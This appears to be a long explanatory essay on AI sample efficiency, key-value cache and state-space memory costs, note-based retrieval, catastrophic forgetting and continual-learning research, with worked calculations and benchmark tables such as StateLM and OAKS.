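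The change from grids to games partly tested this. At first, systems that did well on static puzzles did very poorly on the interactive preview, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that they lacked people's ability to learn on their own. The harness probably caused some of that failure. OpenAI's other example, a randomised challenge in the video game Slay the Spire 2 that Sol won, is weaker evidence than it seems because the game is a sequel. It came out after Sol's training data ended, but players had written about the original for years.

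ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but does not claim that it amounts to human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike court cases and new businesses, which nobody can replay.

### What would count as closing the gap

The clearest demonstration of learning from little data during training would be a model trained from scratch on about 200 million words that matches an adult on comprehension and reasoning as well as grammar. No larger model should have written, chosen or edited those words. Since people also see and hear, the training data could fairly include a hundred billion tokens of video and sound. Researchers could credit scale alone only if they kept the data and training recipe fixed, trained larger and larger models, and saw scores keep rising past the point where the scaling law predicts that extra weights stop helping.

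Companies may reasonably not care that pretraining takes trillions of tokens, because they can spread the cost over billions of sessions. A more useful standard for them is whether a pretrained model can learn a new skill with about as much practice as an educated person needs, for example a programming language from one manual and a week of exercises. Keeping the skill after the session ends is a separate requirement.

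In small games with fixed rules, Astra has arguably met the standard within a session. To extend the claim to ordinary work, testers would need tasks with vague goals and slow feedback, chosen after the developer had fixed the model's weights and unlike any practice material already on sale. They could give a model and a group of newly hired salespeople the same unfamiliar territory, then count how many customer visits each needed before their forecasts of who would buy were reasonably accurate.

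## Keeping state over long work

A model with fixed weights can carry information through a long task by keeping everything it has read in working memory, by compressing it into a summary of fixed size, or by writing notes to a store outside the network and looking them up later. These methods differ in the computing resources they use and how much information they lose, and developers often combine them.

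### A cache that grows with every token

In each layer of a transformer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the key of every earlier token. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the result. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Transformers?*, a survey of rival designs, give the formula:

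Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as new ones arrive, so the software running the model stores them instead of computing them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is:

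M = 2 × L × H × k × b × n

L is the number of layers, H the number of sets of keys and values in each layer, k the length of each key or value, b the bytes per number, and n the number of tokens so far. The 2 covers the key and the value.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of length 128. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 131,072 bytes (128 kilobytes) per token, or about 32 gigabytes for a text of 256,000 tokens. The text itself takes about 4 bytes per token, so the cache is some 30,000 times larger.

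The 32 attention heads in each layer of Mixtral share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would be if each head had its own set. This reduces the memory used per token, but the cache still grows with every token.

Computing time also grows with the length of the text. Fichtl and colleagues give the work for n tokens as proportional to n²w + nw², where w is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Dividing by n gives nw + w² for each new token. If the context is ten times as long, comparing tokens takes ten times as much work for each new token and a hundred times as much for the whole text.

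### A state that stays the same size

A recurrent network keeps one block of numbers, the state, and revises it with every token:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the new token and f is the update that the network learned in training. The network then drops the token. State-space models such as Mamba work the same way, but their update can be trained efficiently in parallel. The memory needed is M = L × s × b, where s is the number of values in each layer's state. The work per token is roughly proportional to w². Neither depends on the length of the text.

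A state-space model with Mixtral's 32 layers and 131,072 two-byte numbers in each would have a state of 8 megabytes, no matter how much text it had read. Mixtral's cache reaches that size after 64 tokens.

A state of fixed size has to discard information. An eight-megabyte state holds about 67 million bits, and picking out one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the state can hold no more than about 4.5 million tokens word for word, however the network encodes them. Real networks lose detail much sooner. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks that compression loses information and that new material interferes with what the state already holds. For example, a recurrent model that has read a year of a client's letters may retain the fact that the client is impatient but lose the number of the disputed invoice.

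Designers therefore mix the two. MiniMax-01, a Chinese model, uses a form of attention that has a fixed-size state and takes less compute in most layers, and full attention in every eighth, because the fixed-size form was poor at retrieving details. According to Fichtl and colleagues, the model handles up to 4 million tokens in use. Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with attention, needs 4 gigabytes of cache for 256,000 tokens where Mixtral needs 32. (Their survey swaps these two figures, but it also describes Jamba's cache as the reduced one, and Mixtral's published configuration gives 32.) A hybrid's cache still grows with the length of the input, but more slowly than it would with full attention in every layer.

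### Notes and retrieval

The third method keeps the record outside the network. At the end of a session the model, or a program, writes down what seems worth keeping. In a later session a search program finds relevant passages and puts them in the context window. The number of tokens the model has to read before answering is:

T = q + m + r × c

q is the length of the question, m the length of the notes that always stay in the window, and r the number of retrieved passages, each c tokens long. With a question of 200 tokens, 3,000 tokens of standing notes and five passages of 400 tokens, T is 5,200, whether the store covers a week or ten years. The store does grow, but 15 million tokens of text fit in about 60 megabytes of disk. The model also has to read each session once to write the notes.

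*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper on the software that supplies models with context, describes four ways that information can fail to reach a model's answer. Suppose a letting agent's AI assistant books a painter whose usual paint makes the tenant ill. The tenant may have mentioned the problem in a phone call that nobody recorded (availability). If the call was recorded, the summary may have said only that the tenant dislikes painting (fidelity), or a search for "decorator" may have missed the note (selection). Or the model may have had the note in its context window and ignored it (utilisation). Qiu attributes the first three failures mainly to the software and the last mainly to the model.

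Larger models do not always write better summaries. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Less is More*, had one model compress a text and another reconstruct it. Across models from 0.6 to 90 billion weights, a larger compressor could make the reconstruction less faithful, partly because larger models more often replaced facts in the source with what they had learned in training. If most invoices in its training data fall due in 30 days, a model might write 30 in a note about a client who has 45 days to pay. Scaling alone could make this worse, though a developer could train against it.

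### What 15 million tokens would hold

Some defenders of scaling argue that a long enough context window would make notes and new architectures unnecessary. In one version of the argument, a worker takes in 30,000 tokens a day, so a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of this intake, enough for a new worker to become competent.

The multiplication is right, but the daily figure covers only reading. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* equates 30,000 tokens with about three research papers and adds 60,000 for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, for a daily total of roughly 100,000. It also estimates that a screen recording at two frames a second and 250 tokens a frame uses 500 tokens a second.

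*Prosaic Continual Learning*, which argues for notes over weight updates, supplies another rate. It imagines an agent that does ten tasks a day and uses 500,000 tokens on each. The window would last very different lengths of time at these rates:

| What goes into the window | Tokens a day | How long 15 million tokens last |
|---|---|---|
| Text a person reads | 30,000 | 500 days |
| Reading and thinking | 100,000 | 150 days |
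| Everything an agent handles in ten long tasks | 5 million | 3 days |
| Eight hours of screen recording | 14.4 million | About 1 day |

The budget suits a claims handler or a contracts clerk whose work arrives as text, but it is too small for jobs that depend on watching something, such as driving, surgery, warehouse work and the video editing that Patel pays people to do. At Epoch AI's rate, a three-hour video interview uses 5.4 million tokens, so the window would fill before the editor had finished watching a third one. Five hundred days of screen recording would take 7.2 billion tokens.

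The memory is also expensive. At Mixtral's 128 kilobytes a token, a cache of 15 million tokens takes about 2 terabytes for a single worker. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, which would hold seven such caches if it held no model. Engineers can compress a cache or move it to cheaper memory when the worker is idle, and newer racks will hold more, so for text the obstacle is price. Video is harder because the cache for 7.2 billion tokens would take nearly a petabyte, and even a hundredfold saving would leave more than 9 terabytes per worker.

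*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a less demanding plan for the same clerk. The agent keeps half of a million-token window free for the current task and fills the other half with short notes, using a thousand tokens per task. Ten tasks a day would fill that half in 50 days, by which time a newer model is supposed to be available to condense the notes. At only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. Longer documentation would stay on disk. The numbers are illustrative, and the author has not tested the proposed method for training models to write such notes.

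### Accuracy as the context grows

A model's context window can hold more text than the model can use. The notes page *long context* cites the company Chroma's 2025 test of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, as evidence that answers become less reliable as the input grows. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes long-context models as taking in far more text than they can reliably use. Epoch AI notes that in Vending Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending business, some models lost large sums well before their windows were full.

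The attention formula suggests one reason. Suppose the one relevant token has a match score 10 points above all the others. Softmax then gives it a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1), where n is the number of tokens in the window. This weight is 96% with 1,000 tokens, 18% with 100,000, and 0.15% with 15 million, so in very long windows the relevant token contributes almost nothing to the output.

In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this flattening and propose multiplying the scores by a factor that grows slowly with length. In the example, the relevant token needs a lead of about 20 points instead of 10 to keep its 96% at 15 million tokens. This is a modest change that doesn't alter the architecture. Real models have many heads and layers, so solving the whole problem may not be so simple.

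### StateLM

A model can also avoid a long context by deleting what it no longer needs. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced StateLM, a set of models trained to edit their own context. The team started from the 4, 8 and 14 billion-weight versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

To answer a question about a long text, StateLM first estimates the text's length and builds a searchable index. It then searches for a likely passage, reads it, writes the useful facts in a notebook, and deletes the passage from its context, leaving a short stub. It repeats this until its notes contain enough to answer the question. The length of its context therefore rises and falls instead of growing steadily. On long chat histories, the largest version took about 22 rounds and made eight deletions per question.

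StateLM's training data came from a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which worked through long novels with the same tools. The researchers kept only runs that reached the right answer and deleted text in time. Some of StateLM's skill is therefore distilled from the larger model. A later round of reinforcement learning added little on most tests.

To measure how accuracy changes with length, they hid one sentence in a long text and asked for the fact in it. They removed the search tool, which would have made the task trivial, so StateLM had to read the whole text piece by piece:

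| Model | 128K tokens | 512K | 1M | 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateLM, 4 billion weights | 95.6% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 32.2% |
| StateLM, 8 billion | 98.3% | 95.6% | 88.9% | 67.2% |
| StateLM, 14 billion | 99.4% | 89.5% | 95.0% | 83.9% |

Ordinary Qwen3 models scored 100% up to 64,000 tokens and only 3% at a million, but the researchers had cut the input off at 128,000 tokens, so the sentence the models had to find was usually missing. The comparison between sizes of StateLM is more informative. With the same method and tools, a model three and a half times larger scored 84% at 2 million tokens, while the smaller one scored 32%. This is evidence that scale improves state-keeping once a model can store notes. The task is simple, though, because the model has only one fact to look for and knows which one.

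The test of chat memory is closer to what a user would want. It asks about past conversations averaging 115,000 tokens:

| Weights | Ordinary Qwen3, 128K window | StateLM, 32K window | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 39.5% | 59.3% | 19.8 |
| 8 billion | 45.4% | 58.9% | 13.5 |
| 14 billion | 54.1% | 64.4% | 10.3 |

The average history fits in the ordinary model's window, so most of the gain probably comes from using the text better rather than seeing more of it. StateLM also achieved this gain with a quarter of the context. Still, the best version got more than a third of the questions wrong and was relatively weak on questions about the user's preferences. The search tool matches keywords, so it tends to miss things people said indirectly.

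The gain halves as the model grows from 4 to 14 billion weights, which fits Qiu's prediction that, as models improve, aids that select and summarise context should often lose value, while systems that obtain and store it should keep theirs wherever a task depends on current information. Three sizes of one model are weak evidence, but the 235-billion-weight Qwen3, given StateLM's tools and no special training, scored 67% on the same test, slightly above the best trained version. By contrast, on questions about long documents, the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 with the same tools and detailed instructions submitted a correct answer at most 30% of the time, and it often failed because it overran its context. The larger model seems to have had most of the skill already.

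### Amodei on the length of training

Amodei said models may give worse answers in long contexts because developers trained them on shorter inputs. This remark made Patel doubt how well skills transfer. Amodei proposed training at the longer length and then finding the memory to serve it. He called both engineering problems and said that nothing prevents longer contexts from working.

Cost seems to be one reason context windows have not grown further. Epoch AI says Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. Patel pointed out that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly that range for two years. He asked whether training on longer passages would also mean fewer samples for the same computation. It would, because a billion tokens make about 122,000 passages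 of 8,192 tokens but only 1,000 passages of a million, and each token in the longer passages needs far more comparisons.

Longer training passages may also change what a model learns. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the passage length. Scores on tests of language understanding and factual knowledge rose until passages reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Accuracy at predicting text peaked at about 8,192 tokens. Runs with passages beyond these lengths did worse even though they used more computation.

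Their explanation is that when the answer is already in the passage, the network can copy it, so training stores less of it in the weights. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on exam questions accompanied by eight documents. Models trained with more relevant documents among the eight did better when the test documents were helpful, but worse when they were misleading or absent. This is a trade-off for a worker's assistant, because a model that relies on its context will also rely on a bad note.

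These results don't refute Amodei. The pretraining tests gave the models no long context to use, so they measured only the drawbacks of training on long contexts, and the models were tiny. Shi et al. (2026), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, conclude that the size of the training dataset sets the best context length, so a company with a thousand times more data might find that a much longer context works best. But the results do weaken the idea that longer context improves a model and requires only more memory.

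### How much needs a new architecture

For text-based work, statefulness now looks mostly like an engineering problem. A fixed model with a notes file passes the basic test, because it can use a fact from last month without being told it again. The remaining failures, such as missed searches and careless summaries, are of a kind that better software and training on note-taking have already reduced. Hendrycks and colleagues would still call this a contortion, and by their strict definition it is emulation, but a user who wants the right invoice number has little reason to care about the difference.

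For work that depends on sight or sound, a fixed-size state, or a hybrid that adds a little attention, is a more natural fit, because the cache is too large to keep and a text summary loses most of what the worker saw or heard. Such hybrids already exist, and whether using one still counts as "scaling alone" depends on how "alone" is defined.

The hardest case is skill that nobody can write down, like a physiotherapist's feel for a stiff shoulder. Epoch AI accepts that a text summary would lose much of this skill, but suggests that a model could store it as a trained cache, a dense set of numbers instead of words. A model's weights could also be changed. Bansal and colleagues temporarily updated the weights of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 on the text it was given, which raised its scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two sets of long-context tests.

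Pathway's Dragon Hatchling is a more radical proposal that keeps its working memory in the connections between its neurons. When activity in one neuron tends to precede activity in another, the connection between them strengthens, so later activity in the first makes activity in the second more likely. The weights from training stay fixed, and the table of connection strengths does not grow with the text. Dragon Hatchling therefore avoids the memory use of a growing cache, but it eventually has to overwrite old material, as any recurrent network does.

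In 2025 Kosowski and his colleagues reported that Dragon Hatchling performed about as well on language and translation tasks as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion weights. The largest is a quarter the size of the smallest StateLM. Matching transformers at predicting text is encouraging for a new design, but it doesn't show that the memory lasts longer or holds more. A better test of memory would give Dragon Hatchling and a hybrid like Jamba the same number of bytes for their state, feed both a year of somebody's correspondence, and count how many details each could still use.

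## Adapting after training

A notes file lets an assistant use last month's facts, but by the sixth month an employee has also become better at the work. The main dispute about adaptation is whether a system has to change its weights to improve in this way, or whether a fixed model can do so through its context window and notes until a newer version replaces it a few months later.

In the abstract of a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan noted that researchers often name continual learning as a major missing component of modern AI. Developers still have good reasons to freeze a model's weights, because new training can erase old skills and long training on changing tasks can make a network lose its ability to learn.

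### Why new learning erases old

Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2, which is correct. Training the network to give 3 for (1, 0) raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but (1, 1) gives 4 instead of 2.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer to both. Training on the new example alone can't find them, because nothing in that example gives a reason to change the second weight. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes the same problem in real networks, where training on a new task changes the weights to reduce that task's error and nothing keeps the error on the old task low. Freezing the weights avoids the damage but prevents new learning, a trade-off researchers call the stability–plasticity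 dilemma.

Training on old and new examples together, which researchers call replay, would find the better weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured how much replay helps a language model that learns six sets of 500 sentences in sequence. When trained only on new material, the model kept 19.3% of its original recall of the first set. When half of each round's training came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8%. However, replay takes training time away from the new material, and each old example is repeated less often as old examples accumulate. Each old sentence came up about twelve times while the model learned the second set, but only about twice while it learned the sixth.

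The damage can also affect skills unrelated to the new task. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 7 billion weights on maths problems substantially lowered its scores on three tests of trivia and common sense. Developers can avoid this by storing what the model learns in an adapter or a learned prefix (extra numbers that the model processes before the user's text), since removing either one restores the original model exactly. But Transformer points out that adapters suit small changes better than large new skills.

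Scale seems to help here. If the new input in the example had been (1, −1), training would have raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount, and the answer to (1, 1) would have stayed at 2. In a wide network, updates for different tasks are less likely to interfere with each other. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites this as one reason larger models forget less, and says pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch. It also notes that developers already train language models in stages on very different material, from web pages to conversations to maths problems with checkable answers, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

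That is a strong argument that forgetting is manageable when developers choose the data, mix in old material and test the result before release. It is weaker for a deployed model, whose users decide what data it receives and in what order. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, so whether size helps is not settled.

Another way to reduce forgetting is to tell the network which task it is doing, so it can use different weights for different tasks. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compared eight learning methods on handwritten digits that arrived a few classes at a time. The methods that gave the network this signal forgot nothing, while the others forgot a great deal. However, digits are an easy case, and in ordinary work nobody labels where one task ends and another begins.

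A language model might infer the task label for itself. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, which Stephanie Chan presented at ICML in 2026, reports new tests of this idea. A model that learns well in context can infer more accurately which task it is facing, and training could then aim its updates at the weights that matter for that task. For instance, a model that recognises a question as Norwegian tax law could update without disturbing what it learned about Danish tax law. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, better in-context learning would make weight updates less likely to cause forgetting, and the two sides of the dispute would need each other's methods.

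### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem from forgetting, because early learning makes later learning worse. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then repeated this with a new pair thousands of times. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the tasks did not get harder.

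In the early tasks the network classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task it had lost the advantage of being deep and did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse at some settings.

Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. The standard reinforcement-learning method worked for the first 2 million steps, then did worse each time the friction of the floor changed. When the friction stayed constant, performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

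Many units in the networks had become dormant, outputting almost nothing whatever the input. In common designs, training doesn't adjust a unit that always outputs zero, so the unit stays dormant. Other units had become near copies of one another, and the weights had often grown large. A new network has none of these faults because it starts with small, random weights.

On a simpler test with scrambled images of digits, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity. Larger networks lost less, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. The researchers didn't test language models, because a study of that kind takes thousands of times as much computation as training one network.

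Language models may lose less of their ability to learn. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists weight decay (a constant pull on the weights towards zero) and layer normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) as common techniques that reduce this loss. Dohare and colleagues agree about weight decay, but in their tests normalisation made the loss worse. They may have used a different kind of normalisation, and the disagreement is a good reason to test language models directly.

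### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep returning a few units to their starting condition. Backpropagation, the usual training procedure, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. Continual backpropagation adds some steps after each adjustment:

1. The program updates a score for how useful each hidden unit is to the units that it feeds.
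2. It counts the units old enough to replace, multiplies that number by a tiny replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, it picks the eligible unit with the lowest score. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
4. It resets the unit's score and age to zero and subtracts 1 from the total.

The score is a running average:

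u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here u is the score, h is the unit's current output, and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A dormant unit contributes nothing, so its score decays.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't change what the network computes when it is added. The zero weights also give it a score of zero, which would make it the first to be replaced, so the program protects it for a set number of updates. Replacements are rare. In one experiment with a replacement rate of one in 100,000, the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

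Continual backpropagation did better on the ImageNet tasks than every other method the team tried. On CIFAR-100, another image collection, the network received five new classes at a time until it had all 100. An ordinary network trained this way ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed the gap. The simulated ant kept improving throughout when the team combined the method with a little weight decay.

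Weight decay alone also preserved plasticity for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, which weakens the case that sustained learning needs a new method. But it did less well with the ant, because it kept the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour.

Sutton has since told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The published experiments do not establish this. In the CIFAR-100 test, the researchers kept training on the old classes to study plasticity separately from forgetting. In the example with two weights, neither unit is dormant, so replacing idle units would not have preserved the old answer.

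### Blocks that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) addresses forgetting in language models. It describes an ordinary transformer as updating at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token but retains nothing once the text is no longer in context, while the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training.

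Their remedy replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C accumulates corrections while it processes C tokens and then applies them together:

θ_new = θ_old − Σ η × g

θ stands for the block's weights, g for the correction suggested by each token, η for the step size, and the sum covers the last C tokens. Suppose the intervals are 512, 4,096 and 32,768 tokens. Over a report of 32,768 tokens, the fast block updates 64 times, the middle one 8 times and the slow one once. If a later chapter pushes something out of the fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and training can carry it back into the fast block's starting weights. The extra computation is modest because only the blocks that are due for an update change at any one time.

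In the most relevant experiment, researchers replaced the feedforward blocks of a Llama model with 8 billion weights with these chains and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the model then learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, one after the other. An ordinary model learning in context lost most of its ability in the first language after learning the second. With three levels of blocks, the modified model did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

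This is good evidence that changing some weights can protect what a model learned earlier in the same session, but evidence that the learning lasts beyond the session is harder to find. In one of the paper's designs, the faster blocks return to their starting weights when their context ends, and Behrouz and colleagues classify learning that disappears with the context as a form of in-context learning.

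When an investor asked whether the work was enough to achieve continual learning, Behrouz said he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He added that people still prepare the data and decide when learning happens. Cost is also an obstacle to selling such a model. A company saves a lot of money by running many users' requests through one set of weights at once, and it loses part of this saving if each user's weights differ.

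### Keeping up through context alone

The case for fixed models depends on how well they follow changes in what they read. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) presents a test of this called OAKS. In OAKS, a model reads a long text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after each piece. The right answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average. For example, the question might be where a character is now, and the model has to give the current room each time, not the first or most often mentioned one.

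One half of the test uses synthetic stories of 128,000 tokens, with 1,200 questions. The other uses 39 novels, with 870 multiple-choice questions checked by people familiar with the books. The score is the share of moments at which the model's answer is right. Fourteen models averaged 39.4% on the stories and 57.5% on the novels.

| Model | Synthetic stories | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 26.4% | 51.3% |
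| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 46.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 75.5% |

The scores on the novels overstate the models' ability, since guessing among five or six options would earn about 18% and a model may remember a famous book from training. The synthetic stories are a cleaner test, and larger models clearly did better on them. Reasoning before answering also helped, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 42.9% to 60.3%, nearly as large a gain as the one from making Qwen3 almost sixty times bigger. Scaling is therefore improving this kind of adaptation on the middle reading of "scaling alone", which includes longer reasoning.

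Kim and colleagues also found that when the true answer changed, a sample of the models switched to the right one only 38% of the time. When it had not changed, they switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time. Some models changed their answers too readily, and others kept old answers too long. Accuracy also fell as the text went on, because a model that missed a fact when it appeared often had no second chance to pick it up.

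Memory software did not solve the problem. A small model scored 24.7% on the stories when answering from the full text and 32.4% with simple retrieval of relevant passages. The best of three systems that write and revise their own notes scored 31.3%, though it did slightly better than simple retrieval on the questions whose answers changed most often. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with retrieval, scoring 51.3%, probably because the newest relevant passage is hard to pick out when dozens of passages mention the same character.

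Stronger models have appeared since, and the trend in the table suggests that they would do better. The test also does not settle half of the dispute, because none of the models tested changed their weights. Kim and colleagues suggest using it next on models that do.

Theory gives some reason to expect the problem to persist. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that tasks in the same context interfere with one another. Information about the earlier task remains in the context, but it has less weight in the answer once a later task is added. A longer context only partly reduces this interference, which is worse when the tasks are similar. An assistant that has read the hotel limits for London could therefore get worse at applying them after it reads the limits for Paris.

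Models can also fail to forget what they should. Qian et al. (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, found that models with a strong memory for their context are not correspondingly good at discarding such material. Kang et al. (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, argue that learning in context reduces catastrophic forgetting and avoids the trade-off between stability and plasticity. It does prevent forgetting in the weights, because they don't change, but interference can still happen in the context window.

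### Notes or weights

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, Lambert argued that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but he thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than an improvement to the language models that companies host now.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends the current approach, in which each new model release inherits and tidies its predecessor's notes and documentation. Experience at a particular firm builds up in those files, while general ability improves through the ordinary training of each new release.

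The post's untested proposal is to train models to write better notes. After each practice task, the model would leave notes for a fresh copy, which would attempt another task. The second task would usually be similar to the first, but about one in ten would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The training program would reward the pair for doing well and penalise long notes.

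The post also argues that if developers released a new model every hour instead of every two months, and each model absorbed the lessons of the previous hour, the result would be indistinguishable from continual learning. This is true, but it assumes that each release learns from its predecessor's work. A firm's private notes do not enter the developer's training data unless the firm agrees, so the new release still has to read them, as its predecessor did.

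In his June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that AI companies use 30–50% of their computation to serve users, and that none of this work improves the model, although it reveals what users want and where the model fails. He also argues that people learn by compressing experience, which helps them generalise. He compares a model's context window to a person's perfect recall of random numbers, which he says does not make anyone wise.

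Limited weights push a network to find the reason behind its examples instead of storing each one, but a written note can also hold that reason. A clerk who has worked out why the firm approved 10,000 expense claims can judge a claim unlike any of them, while a clerk who only remembers the decisions has to search through them. If the reason is "managers approve a taxi when the last train has gone", a model that can read the decisions can write it down in one sentence.

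The case for weights is therefore strongest for patterns that nobody can put into words and for skills that build on one another. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies the second as the biggest remaining gap. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, but language models do not reliably get this speedup in an entirely new field, despite all they have already learned.

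Context distillation could combine the two approaches. A model first answers questions with some material in its context window, and training then adjusts its weights until it gives the same answers without the material. According to the essay, notes, retrieval and distillation may together be enough, with cost as the main obstacle. The essay considers it equally possible that something more fundamental has to change, because present systems, unlike brains, have a hard boundary between the current context and everything earlier.

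The opposing camp has commercial backing too. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features the founders of Engram, a start-up that wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company the way an employee of several years does. *Prosaic Continual Learning* raises the practical objection that each customer's version is tied to one model, so the work has to be repeated when a better model comes out.

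### A firm whose rules change every month

Suppose a firm's expenses assistant works from 200 rules of about 100 tokens each, and ten of the rules change on the first of every month.

With a fixed model, the firm puts the current handbook in the context window. At 20,000 tokens it fits easily, and the assistant applies a new hotel limit as soon as somebody edits the text. If the firm sends out amendments instead, and the assistant keeps them all, after a year the context contains the original rules plus 120 amendments, with several versions of some limits. The assistant then has the problem that OAKS measures, with the added risk that it keeps applying the old figure. The firm can avoid this by overwriting each rule when it changes.

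A notes file works the same way if the assistant does the overwriting itself. This saves the firm some labour, but a mistaken edit in March will affect every claim until somebody notices it. The next release of the model will use the same file and may be better at spotting the mistake.

Updating the weights is harder. If the firm trains the assistant each month on the ten new rules without replay, the assistant risks losing most of the other 190, as the language model in *In-Cell Learning* lost most of its first set. Replay requires an accurate list of the rules now in force, because last year's training material includes limits that no longer apply, and the firm could have put that list in the context window instead. Replay also covers a smaller share of the old material as it accumulates. If each month brought 500 sentences and the firm used the same amount of training as *In-Cell Learning*,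 replay would include only about half of the old sentences by the twenty-fourth month.

Retraining only occasionally avoids some of this work but leaves the assistant out of date between runs. A firm that retrains on the first day of each quarter would have up to 20 outdated rules, a tenth of the handbook, in the last month of the quarter.

A current handbook in the context window is therefore the better method for the rules. Weight updates are more useful for the part of the job that changes slowly. If the assistant handles 20,000 claims a year and auditors later mark which were false, updating the weights on those cases could teach it what a doctored receipt tends to look like, which a written note would capture only roughly. An adapter would suit this purpose because the firm can remove it if the assistant starts rejecting honest claims. The combination resembles Behrouz and colleagues'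 design, which also keeps fast-changing and slow-changing material separate, but the firm can build it from existing parts.

### Douglas's forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. As of early October 2026, published evidence did not show that this had happened, if "solved" means that a model keeps learning by updating its weights while people use it.

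The best demonstration on language models, *Nested Learning*, predates the forecast year, and its largest test used a model with 8 billion weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, from May 2026, found no universal method for retaining what a model learns in context beyond that context. In June, Patel still described learning on the job as the next big breakthrough. In August, *In-Cell Learning* showed a language model losing four fifths of its recall of the first set of sentences after five further updates. Private results could be better. In February, even Amodei allowed a year or two, more time than Douglas did.

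The forecast looks more plausible if "satisfying" means that users stop noticing the gap. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that leading models can now learn quickly within a session, and notes carry some of that learning into the next one. But in March, the models tested in OAKS, including one of Google's best at the time, still lost track of changing facts, and nobody has published a comparable score for the models released since.

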